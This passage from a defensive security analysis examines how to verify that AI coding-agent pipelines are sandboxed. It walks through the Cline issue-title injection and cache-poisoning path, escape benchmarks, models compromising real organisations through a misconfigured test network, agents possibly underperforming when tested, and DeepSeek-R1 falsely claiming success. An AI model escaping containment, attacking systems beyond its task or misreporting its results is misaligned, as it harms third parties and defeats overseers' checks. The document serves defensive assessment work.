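In a build system, an attack can pass through several downstream components before it does any harm. Cline is an open-source coding agent whose maintainers used another agent, Claude, to answer new issues. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the security researcher Adnan Khan as saying they did this to reduce their workload. Any GitHub user could start Claude by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands.

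*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how a stranger could have compromised Cline's releases through an issue title. The title could cause the agent to install the stranger's software, which could then alter a shared cache of files that build jobs reuse to save time. A separate job, which published a new version of Cline every night, loaded files from the same cache. That job held the credentials for publishing Cline to three public registries, and Khan says an attacker could have used them to compromise the production releases too.

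GitHub normally runs each build job on a fresh virtual machine, which is stronger isolation than any of the laptop sandboxes in Pillar's report. That isolation would not have blocked this path, because the cache remained after the machine was gone. An assessor who looked only at the issue-sorting job would have noticed that the agent had too many permissions but would have missed the release credentials, which belonged to another job.

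The attack path Khan reported existed from 21 December 2025 until 9 February 2026. On 17 February, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line package, which stayed available for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says the attacker had found Khan's test of the attack before Khan published it, and that Cline had known of the flaw since Khan reported it on 1 January. SafeDep, however, says nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the publishing credential. The newsletter's account is plausible, and if it is correct, the attacker stole a credential before the maintainers removed the issue-sorting agent, and that credential still worked eight days after the removal.

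An attacker who steals a publishing credential can reach everyone who installs the software. After an attack bot stole the credential for LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use, people downloaded the compromised package nearly 47,000 times in three hours, according to Help Net Security. The bot got in through a compromised security scanner rather than through an issue, but the release step was just as vulnerable.

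### A definition based on paths

These cases suggest a way to decide whether a pipeline is sandboxed. List everything the agent can write, then every program that will read any of it. Add whatever those programs can write as a result, and repeat until nothing new appears. In symbols, if $W_0$ is everything the agent can write, then

$$W_{k+1} = W_k \cup \mathrm{out}(\mathrm{readers}(W_k)),$$

where $\mathrm{readers}(W_k)$ is the set of programs that read anything in $W_k$, and $\mathrm{out}$ gives everything those programs can write. The list is complete when $W_{k+1} = W_k$. A pipeline is sandboxed against a stated harm if every path that could lead to that harm ends at a check or at something harmless.

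"Write" has to include sending messages as well as changing files. Docker acts on a request even though the request changes no file in the project, and the same is true of a pull request or a reply to a tool server. A definition limited to files would not cover the privileged services at all.

A check counts only if it examines what will actually take effect, does so beforehand, and the attacker can't alter the check or manipulate its result. The approval prompts in Wiz's GhostApproval tests don't meet this standard because they named the wrong file. A second agent that reviews the first one's work doesn't meet it either, because it reads text that the attacker may have influenced, so it belongs on the list as another reader.

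A path is harmless if, for example, the last program only displays the text to a person or runs the agent's file inside a boundary at least as strict as the agent's own. Running a test in the agent's sandbox, with no extra credentials, gives an attacker nothing the agent didn't already have.

Cohen and colleagues recommend that security teams ask similar questions about what the agent can write, which components read it, and which of those execute code outside the agent's policy. The Cline case shows why an assessor has to repeat the questions for each component. A routine nightly job was the first component to read the altered cache, and the harm came from what that job could publish.

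### The bug-fix task, path by path

Suppose the shell sandbox on the developer's laptop lets the agent write anywhere in the project folder. Suppose also that her company's build system checks every pull request and a second agent reviews it. The agent would then have these main paths out of the sandbox.

| What the agent writes | What reads it | Possible harm | Where the path could end |
|---|---|---|---|
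| The export function | The build system, then customers' machines | Sabotaged code reaches customers | A person reviews the code before merging it |
| Editor, hook and Git settings | The developer's editor | A command runs with her rights | The sandbox refuses the write, or the editor shows her the exact command first |
| Programs installed in the project folder | Editor extensions | A command runs with her rights | The extensions run inside the same sandbox |
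| Build scripts | The build system | An attacker's code reaches the release job | The build has no secrets and shares no cache with releases |
| The pull request's description | The reviewing agent | The agent approves a bad change | The reviewing agent can comment but not merge |
| The project's rules file | Later sessions, including colleagues' | Planted instructions persist | A person reviews every change to the file |
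| Requests to Docker | Docker on the laptop | The agent gets her keys | The agent has a separate Docker in a virtual machine |

Build scripts show how an assessor traces a path to harm. The agent changes a script and opens a pull request, and the build system runs the script before anyone has read it. If that build can read the company's secrets, the path already leads to harm. If the company has withheld them, the assessor checks what the build can write to, and finds a cache that the release job loads overnight. By the time a reviewer rejects the pull request the next morning, the release job has already used the altered files.

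Giving unreviewed builds their own cache keeps their files out of the cache that reviewed builds use. Unreviewed builds then pass on only a pass or fail mark and a log. The log goes back to the bug-fix agent and perhaps to the reviewing agent, both of which are already on the list of programs to examine. The reviewing agent's permissions still matter because the log may contain instructions.

The laptop's sandbox settings don't show whether the release job shares a cache or whether the reviewing agent can merge. The agent's vendor can't supply that evidence either, so it has to come from the people who run the build system and the code-hosting service.

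Refusing the write is usually the simplest way to close a path, but it sometimes prevents the agent from doing its work. If the export bug comes from a faulty build script, the agent has to edit that script. The company then needs a later check, such as requiring a person to approve any changed build script before the build system runs it. The path for the export function always needs a later check, and a reviewer may miss a well-hidden flaw. The company can therefore claim much more confidently that its pipeline is sandboxed against stolen keys than against sabotaged code.

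### Whether trusting a folder accepts the risk

Google downgraded the Antigravity findings on the grounds that an attacker would need to deceive the user or get her to trust a repository containing planted instructions. Anthropic made a related argument about GhostApproval. On this view, a developer who tells her editor to trust a folder has accepted that its contents may run on her machine.

When the attacker wrote the whole repository, a vendor can reasonably say that the trust prompt was the place to stop the attack. Editors of this kind run a trusted project's automatic tasks whether or not an agent is present, so the attacker could include a malicious task and wait for it to run, and the agent adds little to that risk.

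The argument doesn't fit the bug-fix task. The developer is right to trust the folder, which belongs to her own company, and the attacker wrote only an issue. But if the agent turns text from that issue into a task that the editor runs, the folder now contains something that wasn't there when she decided to trust it. In 2025, Check Point Research found a version of this problem in Codex, which has since been fixed. Codex tied its trust to a configuration file's location, so an attacker could replace a harmless entry with a malicious one and the user would get no new prompt.

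The argument is even weaker for a security review like the one in the AI Now Institute's demonstration, because the user opens the folder to find out whether its code is safe.

The argument also implies that trusting a folder cancels the sandbox's protection, which would make the sandbox of little use in ordinary work. Developers do most of their work in folders they trust, and a sandbox is supposed to protect them there if something misleads the agent. Cursor evidently recognized this, since it fixed its hook flaw as a high-severity vulnerability even though the hook file was inside the user's own project.

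OpenAI and the Gemini CLI team argued more narrowly that the Docker risk depends on a setting or is documented. A careful customer can use that information to keep Docker out of the agent's reach, but a laptop is still exposed if somebody allowed the connection and forgot about it. Vendors can reasonably prioritize flaws by how difficult they are to attack. An assessor of the developer's company still has to check whether the attack path is open on the company's machines, however the vendor classified the report.

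## Why it is hard to verify that an agent pipeline is sandboxed

An assessor can check whether a particular path is open on the company's machines by trying it. If the bug-fix agent's test run sends a file to an outside server, that single attempt disproves the company's claim to its customer. If the attempt fails, it shows only that one route was closed on one laptop at that time, which is not enough to establish the company's broader claim.

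### Why a pass proves less than a failure

The argument has four premises.

1. To call a pipeline sandboxed against a stated harm is to make a claim about every path to that harm, under every configuration in use, for as long as the claim stands.
2. A test tries some of those paths, under one or a few configurations, for a short time.
3. If the test produces the harm, at least one path is open.
4. If it doesn't, a path, configuration or moment outside the test may still be open.

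A failed test therefore refutes the claim, while a passed test only supports it. In symbols, the claim is

$$\forall x \in X,\ c \in C,\ t \in T:\ B(x,c,t),$$

where $B(x,c,t)$ means that the pipeline blocks path $x$ under configuration $c$ at moment $t$. A single counterexample is enough to make it false.

The fourth premise matters less when the design leaves few paths, so removing paths helps verification more than adding tests. Disconnecting a machine from the network blocks every network path, and nobody has to test each one. A coding agent usually can't work on such a machine, but the company can force all the agent's traffic through one filter, which the assessor can examine closely.

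How much support a pass gives depends on how likely the test was to find a gap. Let $g$ be the chance, before the test, that the pipeline has a gap, and $d$ the chance that the test would find it. If the test never raises a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{gap} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{g(1-d)}{g(1-d) + (1-g)}.$$

If an assessor starts with a 30% estimate that the sandbox has a gap ($g = 30\%$), passing a test that would find 80% of gaps lowers the estimate to about 8%, but passing one that would find 20% lowers it only to about 26%. Test reports rarely estimate this detection rate, $d$, and most of the problems below reduce it.

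Repeating the same attempt raises $d$ less in a sandbox test than in a test of prompt-injection resistance, because a firewall that blocks a connection once will usually block it again. Sandbox testers can raise $d$ more by varying their attempts.

### Paths missing from the inventory

An assessor can only test the paths she knows about. People tend to list each part of a pipeline by its purpose, but a part may do more than its purpose suggests. For example, in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. AISI put the agent in a sandbox, blocked outside network access except through internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out where it was and why.

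The agent identified AISI from its network configuration and certificates, and an employee from a username in the settings. One request to the model service returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, from which the agent reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. An inventory would probably have listed that service as "access to language models", an accurate description that omits the research history. AISI hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

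OpenClaw explored its sandbox because AISI asked it to, and it gathered information but did not take over the host. An attacker who controlled a company's agent could ask for the same search and use the results to plan the next step. Assessors can also ask an agent to explore its own sandbox, which takes little effort and can find entries missing from the list, but can't show that the list is complete.

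### Offline environments that were online

Even a complete inventory would record only what somebody believes about each path, and that belief can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes an example. Anthropic had given Claude models security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. An outside partner, Irregular, ran the environment, and neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left its machines connected to the internet.

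In six runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real company's website. When the model couldn't reach the simulated target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed its transcripts. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then hadn't detected anything.

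Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, which insisted that this was not a "sandbox escape". CyberScoop quotes a post in which Irregular says internet access was "unintentionally made available". Irregular's distinction is fair, since Anthropic's models used an open connection and didn't have to break anything. This kind of fault is hard to find because it lies in how the environment was set up, so a tester who attacked the isolation software might have found it sound.

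Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these incidents with one at AISI, where Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the declared and effective configurations both allowed the connection, and the problem was how the model used it.

Asking the agent whether it is online is an easy check, but it would have worked badly in Irregular's environment. The models had read that they were offline, and for most of each run they believed it. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but decided it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the (genuine) security certificates and partly because the system date was in 2026.

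A second way to check a sandbox is to look for damage in a sample of past sessions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found the break-ins in six of them. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later and much larger review, which found four cases, all in environments built by the same partner. Trying to connect to an outside server from one of the affected machines before any exercise began could have exposed the fault in seconds.

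### Pinned plugins that nobody checked

The code an agent loads can also differ between the declared and effective configurations. A plugin adds functions to an agent and normally runs with the agent's permissions. A marketplace can stop a plugin from changing after review by pinning it, which means recording the identifier of the exact version that passed.

In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code while the pin still looked correct. An assessor could therefore have learned from a company's list of pinned versions what it had approved, but not what was on its laptops.

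Automatic plugin updates made the problem worse. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and that each update repeated the unchecked step. When the marketplace approved a new version, malicious code could therefore reach an installed plugin without any action by the user. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. At publication, Microsoft had no fix for Copilot, and Google had deprecated Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

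IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub said its own platform rejects the misleading version names the attack depends on. The researchers replied that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere. Both statements can be true, and a company can check where its plugins come from to see which applies to it.

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, so it has an interest in making the danger sound large. Its figure of "millions of agents" counts those that the flaw could have exposed, and the 26,000 and 134,000 agents it also mentions come from its earlier research on malicious and hijacked skills. But it had working demonstrations against all four products, and two vendors shipped fixes after its disclosure, so there is little doubt that the flaw is real. Assessors can check for it by comparing the version on disk with the pinned version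 at installation and after every update.

### Safe parts that combine badly

A build job with no direct internet access and a company package server that accepts requests only from inside the network could each pass its own test. But if the server fetches any address on request, the build job can reach the internet through it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under evaluation in July 2026 reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after OpenAI had relied for isolation on an internal package service that itself had internet access.

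The number of possible combinations grows quickly as a pipeline gains components and settings. A pipeline with 12 components has 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Configurations grow even faster. Ten on/off settings allow 1,024 configurations, and a test usually covers one. Most of these combinations are harmless, but verifying the sandbox requires establishing that they are.

The company can reduce the number of possible configurations by locking settings for every developer. In Claude Code, for example, an administrator can lock the settings that forbid retries outside the sandbox and stop the program when the sandbox can't start. Locking two of the ten settings leaves 256 configurations, and locking all ten leaves only one, provided the locks work.

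### Changes after the test

A test result can also become outdated at any time after the test. Some changes, such as a new version of the agent, leave a record that the company can use to trigger a new test, but others don't. Red Hat (2026) points out that a tool server's replies can change without a commit, review or automated check on the company's side. The settings file still names the same server, so comparing it with last month's version would show no difference.

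Build systems have a similar weakness when they refer to an outside automation script by branch name. Each build runs whatever is on that branch at the time, which may not be the code somebody reviewed.

A pipeline with many components can change often even if each component rarely does. If a pipeline has 20 components and each has an independent 5% chance of changing in a given week, the chance that nothing changes is about 36% over one week and 2% over four. The 5% figure is invented, and it is probably too low for agents that release new versions daily.

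### SandboxEscapeBench

Even with a complete inventory and correct settings, the company could still depend on a boundary with an undiscovered flaw. No assessor can test for that flaw directly, but researchers can measure how well agents exploit known weaknesses, which gives some idea of how much depends on the boundary being sound.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a container. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and AISI, built 18 tasks, each with a deliberate weakness in a container or the software around it. The agent started in a container inside a virtual machine and succeeded if it retrieved a secret text from the virtual machine's files. The virtual machine kept agents that escaped the container from reaching the researchers'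 own systems.

Each model was told that its goal was to escape, but not which weakness was present. It had five runs per task, each with up to 2.5 million tokens.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Estimated time for a specialist | Result in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | Large models usually escaped |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | Large models usually escaped |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs |
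| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | No escapes |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | No escapes |

The easiest tasks contained configuration mistakes, including access to Docker, which the three vendors in the previous section treated differently. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of attempts.

Within two months, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per run, and Claude Mythos Preview solved each task in at least one of five runs. The larger budget can't fully explain this result, since three other new models with the same budget failed about twice as many runs as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview crashed the sandbox in all 14 of its failed runs. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in a real deployment it would attract attention and end the agent's session, but this assumes that somebody is monitoring the deployment.

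These results don't show how often an agent would escape from a patched and carefully configured container. The researchers planted the weaknesses, all of which were already known, and nobody tried to detect the attacks. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which predates the newer results, notes that every successful escape used a weakness that was already public. This is mildly encouraging for companies that install updates promptly, but it is little evidence about undiscovered flaws, which the benchmark wasn't designed to find. The researchers recommend treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a virtual machine should be the minimum, with a container inside it.

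The researchers tried to leave exactly one way out of each of the benchmark's environments, but during development the models found others. AISI's summary mentions one such path, while the updated paper lists four. Two relied on default login details for the virtual machine, and two used a different kernel flaw from the one the researchers had chosen. Because the score is the same whichever way the agent gets out, the researchers look for unintended paths by reading the transcripts of successful runs. A company should expect to have overlooked some exits from its own sandbox, since a team of specialists overlooked them in environments it had built to study escapes.

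### Test agents that give up

A failed escape is evidence that the sandbox works only if the agent made a serious attempt. In the original benchmark tests, GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 always kept going. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, and the researchers couldn't establish why. An assessor who chose GPT-5.2 because it was newer would therefore have run a weaker test.

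Refusals also make a sandbox hard to verify. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the start, and in about 46% of its runs it wrote something that resembled a refusal partway through, though it often continued. An attacker can look for a model or wording that avoids refusals, so an assessor shouldn't count refusals as evidence about the boundary.

An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenClaw worked out that it was in an evaluation, and AISI warns that an agent that does this might deliberately underperform. Removing every clue may not help, because an unusually empty environment is itself a clue. Nothing in the benchmark results indicates that GPT-5.2 deliberately underperformed, but its transcripts alone might not reveal it.

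The opposite error casts doubt on the third premise, that a failed test refutes the claim. DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 87% of its failed runs, so an assessor who relied on its reports would have concluded that sandboxes had been breached when they had held. The benchmark avoids this error by accepting only the exact secret text as proof.

Testers can strengthen an escape test by telling the agent what they know about the sandbox boundary. When Marchand and colleagues named the weakness in advance, Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks roughly doubled, although GPT-5 gained little beyond a faster start. Success also rose with the number of tokens, so a report that an agent failed to escape should state the model, its token limit, what it knew and whether it gave up. Even then, the researchers warn that failure at one token limit doesn't rule out a weakness.

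### Hosted agents

If the bug-fix agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the company can't inspect most of the sandbox boundary. It can run commands inside its own session, but it can't read the vendor's firewall rules or record traffic on the vendor's network. The next session may run on a different machine with a different fault. The company would also need the vendor's permission for any test that might affect other customers.

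Anthropic was in a similar position with Irregular. It had full transcripts of what its models did and more expertise than most customers, but for about three months it still relied on a mistaken understanding of another organization's network. An ordinary customer who receives a one-page description of a vendor's sandbox has less information.

The customer can ask for evidence that is independent of the vendor's description, such as network logs for its own sessions or a report from a tester who had access to the vendor's settings. It can also restrict the agent's credentials, which limits the damage the agent can do wherever it runs.

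### What narrows the doubt

The most direct check is a probe, a small program that the tester runs in the same place as the agent's commands. It tries to read a dummy key, write outside the project folder or connect to the tester's server. A probe tests the configuration actually in effect, and unlike a test agent, it never refuses or stops early. But it covers only the routes programmed into it and only the process from which it starts. In Claude Code, for example, a probe run as a shell command doesn't test hooks or local tool servers, which run outside the shell sandbox.

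A probe may fail to connect because the sandbox blocked it or because the probe itself is broken. The tester can tell which by opening a hole in the sandbox, checking that the probe gets through, then closing the hole and running the probe again. SandboxEscapeBench includes a version of this check. Every task has a reference solution that exploits the planted weakness, which confirms that an escape is possible and that the scoring detects it. Passing such a check shows only that the probe can detect that kind of hole, and it may still miss others.

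Recording network traffic from outside the sandbox can reveal connections that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic believes that a more thorough review of network logs, live monitoring and careful validation of every internet path beforehand could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. The recorder has to be somewhere the agent can't alter it. It captures only traffic that occurs, so it misses an open path that no program has used yet. It usually can't read encrypted traffic, so stolen code sent to an approved address may look like ordinary work.

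Rebuilding every session from the same image, a saved copy of a whole system, deals with drift, so an assessor can learn something about today's session from a test of last week's. Rebuilding also removes anything an attacker planted on the disk. But any flaw in the image returns with each rebuild, and what the agent fetches afterwards, such as tool replies and plugin updates, can still change. Rebuilding also doesn't reset a shared cache outside the machine, and the attack on Cline's releases could spread through such a cache. The method suits build systems better than laptops, where developers want to keep their work from one day to the next.

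Remote attestation lets a customer check a machine that somebody else runs. As the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, and a protected part of the hardware signs the result with a key that the software can't extract. The customer compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. This could greatly reduce the need to trust a vendor's description, but it identifies the software without showing that it is secure. The fingerprint usually describes the machine only at startup, and the customer still has to trust the hardware's maker. Attestation also doesn't cover anything outside the machine, so a correctly attested machine on a misconfigured network could have had the same open connection as the machines in Irregular's environment.

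Of these methods, only formal verification can establish a claim about every case, by proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for all the inputs the specification covers. The effort required limits it to small programs. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, took a research team years, and Linux has tens of millions of lines. For a coding agent, the realistic candidates are small enforcement parts, such as the code that checks whether an address is on the allowlist.

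A proof that a sandbox meets its specification does not rule out attacks that the specification allows. Even if Anthropic had correctly proved that Cowork's original network filter passed only approved addresses, an attacker could still have collected a user's files through an account at one of those addresses.

Retesting after every change keeps the other evidence current. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) relays advice to recheck an agent's behaviour whenever its software, dependencies or default settings change. One of the flaws in that report shows why defaults need rechecking. A mistake in how Codex decided which files to mark read-only let attackers alter its rules file, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

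Since some changes leave no record, the company also needs to run tests on a schedule. If a hole opens at a random time and the test can detect it, it will go undetected for about 15 days on average with monthly testing and about 12 hours with daily testing.

### A probe plan for network access

Suppose the company claims only that, while the agent works on the bug fix, nothing it starts or uses on the developer's laptop can send data anywhere except to the model provider, the company's own repository and the package registry. A tester sets up her own server and domain name, and records traffic on the office network. She then tries to send data out by seven routes.

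| Route | Expected result | What it means if data gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's server, by name | Blocked | There is no working egress control |
| The same server, by numeric address | Blocked | The control checks only names |
| A name lookup that contains a test phrase | The phrase never reaches her name server | Lookups can carry data even when connections fail |
| A connection that isn't web traffic | Blocked | The filter covers only web traffic |
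| Her server, by way of the package registry or proxy | Refused | An approved service forwards requests |
| Her own account at the approved code host | Refused | The approval covers the whole site, not one repository |
| Other services on the laptop and office network | Refused, unless listed | A program outside the sandbox may act for the agent |

She tries each route from five starting points: a shell command, the project's test run, the agent's web-fetching tool, a hook and the local tool server. She does this under three conditions: the agent starts normally, a component that the sandbox needs is missing, or the developer has approved a retry outside the sandbox. That makes at most 105 probes, and somewhat fewer in practice because some starting points, such as the web-fetching tool, can't use every route. A script can run nearly all of them without supervision.

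Each probe carries its own random code, so she can match whatever arrives to the attempt that sent it. She first opens a separate hole for each route and confirms that the probe gets through. The holes must be separate because putting her server on the allowlist, for example, tests the first probe but not the name-lookup probe. She closes the holes before the real run and checks afterwards that they are still closed.

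She then compares the probe's output, the recorder's log and her server's log. If all three show nothing, the route was probably closed. If the probe reports a failure but its code reached her server, data can leave even though no answer comes back, which is enough for theft. If her server received something that the recorder missed, the laptop has a connection that the recorder doesn't cover, perhaps through a phone. If the recorder logged the attempt but her server didn't, the sandbox let it out and something else stopped it, possibly the office firewall, which won't be there when the developer works from home.

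On a laptop with only Claude Code's shell sandbox switched on, the probes from the hook and the tool server should get through. The upload to the tester's own account may also get through if the filter allows the entire code host. The company could then run the whole program in a virtual machine with a stricter filter outside it, or tell its customer that the claim covers only shell commands.

If every probe fails, the company has good evidence about one laptop, with the versions installed that day. The probes don't test whether the agent could leak a key by copying it into a public pull request, because that uses an approved address for its approved purpose. To cover other laptops and later dates, the company can rerun the full plan whenever a version or setting changes, and run the simplest probe from each starting point before every session. If a code from any of these probes reaches the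 server, the agent shouldn't start.

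## What current maturity models and standards ask for, and on what evidence

Few published frameworks would require the company to run probes like these before calling its agents sandboxed. Most grade an organisation on whether it has a policy, a responsible person and a testing programme. Those that mention sandboxing usually let the assessor choose the evidence, so a company could score well while one of its laptops has an open connection.

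Six frameworks could apply to the bug-fix agent. The *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, grades a company's whole AI security programme. OWASP has two maturity models: the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), and the older Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), whose team discusses AI in *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026). The SANS Institute, a security training company, offers a *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026). *The AI-Powered SDLC*, from Defra, the UK's environment department, grades how far development teams have adopted AI. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a list of testable requirements. The table compares the five that deal mainly with security.

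| Framework | Agents that build software | Prompt injection | Sandboxing | Basis for a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISMM | One category of twelve | Guardrails and incident plans | Isolation to limit damage | Logs, configurations and other records |
| Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model | A tier for agents that execute code | Occasional attack tests at a low level | Not in the level descriptions | A match with written descriptions |
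| SAMM | A concern about AI-generated code | Guidance planned | Left to more specific frameworks | Answers to a questionnaire |
| SANS | Agents in general | One question on testing, part of another | Not named | A document, policy or metric for Stage 3 and above |
| AISVS | Agents in general | Screening of inputs and tool replies | Isolation of tools | Testing, inspection or audit |

### Coverage of coding agents

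Of the maturity models, the AISMM comes closest to describing the company's situation. Its category for AI-supported development covers coding assistants such as Copilot and Cursor, and AI components in the software supply chain. But the controls that matter for the bug-fix agent are spread across the model, so an assessor who looked only at the development category would miss most of the pipeline. Application security covers restrictions on tools and MCP servers, identity management covers the agent's credentials, infrastructure covers network isolation, and incident response covers plans for handling an injection.

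The AISMM also labels each objective by whether the company runs its AI model on its own infrastructure, uses one through a cloud platform, or gets one directly from a provider. A company that only uses models directly from a provider can filter out objectives that don't apply to it. The bug-fix agent uses a provider's model but runs commands on a developer's laptop, so filtering by where the model runs could hide objectives about where the commands run.

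OWASP's adoption model avoids this problem by classifying the agent itself. It has six tiers, from AT0 (tools that staff adopt without the company's knowledge) to AT5 (agents that the company built). The bug-fix agent fits AT4, the tier for an agent that "generates and executes code with local/cloud privileges". The company then finds its governance level, from 0 (unaware) to 3 (continuous oversight), and a coloured grid shows whether that level is adequate for the tier.

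If a company's governance level is too low for an agent's tier, the company can either improve its controls or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy. This advice is practical because removing shell access takes minutes, while raising a governance level may take a year. But the tier is too coarse to distinguish an agent with a developer's full rights from one inside a locked virtual machine, and these need very different amounts of oversight.

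SAMM "does not explicitly reference AI", although its team argues that practices such as threat modelling, testing and incident response still apply to AI. The team discusses the risks of AI inside a company's products and of flaws in code that AI writes. The bug-fix agent adds a third risk, that an attacker can use it to run commands before any code reaches a product. SANS's questions include agents "running in your environment", but its question on secure development concerns companies that build AI systems.

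Defra's framework has twelve technical dimensions, including AI-assisted coding, and five cultural ones. None is named for security, though the governance and compliance dimension may partly cover it. Because the framework measures adoption, a team could presumably score higher by giving agents more work. That may be a reasonable aim for a development team, but a higher score doesn't show that the agents are safe, and the extra work could increase the team's exposure.

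In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) extended its guidance on secure software development to generative AI. The extension is for organisations that develop AI models or build them into products, and it has little for a company that only wants to restrict a coding agent. NIST's newer work is more relevant. In 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents. OpenAI's enterprise guidance also cites an AI Agent Standards Initiative by NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the center's summary of public responses on agent security. An assessor can't pass or fail a company on either the initiative or the summary.

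### Injection programmes without a pass mark

SANS asks how rigorously a company tests its AI systems against prompt injection and other attacks. At Stage 2, ordinary security tests include AI systems but don't examine them deeply. Stage 3 requires "basic adversarial emulation" and defenses matched to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Stage 4 requires a dedicated team and automated attacks in the build system.

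No stage requires a particular result. A company whose agent followed most planted instructions could still reach Stage 4 by measuring this automatically. This is defensible in a model of an organisation's practices, since a company that measures its failures is better placed to fix them. But a customer who hears "Stage 4 for injection testing" might reasonably think the agent passed.

The overall score can also hide a lack of injection testing. SANS divides its fifteen questions equally among three pillars: protecting AI systems, using AI for security work, and governance. If a pillar's score is the average of its five answers, a company that does no injection testing scores 0 on that question but still gets 3.2 for the protection pillar if it scores 4 on the other four.

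SANS applies two caps, but both compare pillars with each other, so neither would catch this. The first limits the overall stage to one above the governance stage. The second limits it to one above the lowest pillar score, which makes the first redundant if stages and scores use the same scale. The second cap can also hold down a company's stage for the wrong reason. A company with excellent protection and governance can't get beyond Stage 2 if its security team scores 1 for its own use of AI.

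AISVS is more specific about defenses. *付録 D*, a partly Japanese copy of a control inventory from the March 2026 draft, lists an injection detection service, enforcement of an order of trust among instructions, and cleaning of third-party content. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the released version also requires companies to screen MCP tool replies for indirect injection before the model receives them. This requirement would apply directly to the tool server in the bug-fix task.

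A company could meet the detection requirement by installing a classifier that blocks every known attack, although such classifiers often fail against attackers who adapt. The draft inventory also includes tests in which attackers try to evade the defense, and it lists testing only known patterns as a common mistake. An assessor who applied the detection requirement without the evasion tests would learn little about resistance. Even an assessor who applied both might miss 0DIN's harmless-looking error message.

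### Different meanings of isolation

No SANS question mentions a sandbox. The closest criteria are credentials limited to what each agent needs and, at Stage 4, "execution guardrails for agent API calls". The AISMM's published descriptions mention network isolation and "blast-radius isolation" (limiting how far damage can spread). A company could meet either requirement by isolating its cloud accounts, without changing anything on its laptops.

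General security controls can be even less demanding. In NIST's main catalogue, SP 800-53, the control for process isolation (SC-39) requires organisations to "maintain a separate execution domain for each executing system process". Modern operating systems already do this by giving each program its own memory, so a laptop with no sandbox can comply. Open Security Architecture, a community project, interprets the same control much more strictly for agents. In its version, a compromised session can't reach another session's files or network connections, and high-risk agents may need gVisor or a microVM. A company that reports compliance with SC-39 should specify which interpretation it means.

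The AISVS draft inventory calls for tools and plugins to run in a container, a virtual machine, an operating-system sandbox or WebAssembly (a format for running code in a restricted environment). Separate items limit each tool's outgoing connections and require the system to detect sandbox escapes and quarantine the tool responsible. Another item ties each approval to the exact action, to "prevent approve-one-execute-another". This would have addressed the GhostApproval flaw, in which the approval prompt showed one file and the tool changed another.

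These controls apply to the tools an agent calls. The inventory's sandboxing list has no item for the main weakness in Pillar's findings, an editor or build system that later runs what the agent wrote. A company could put every tool in a container, meet that part of the list, and still have an unsandboxed pipeline.

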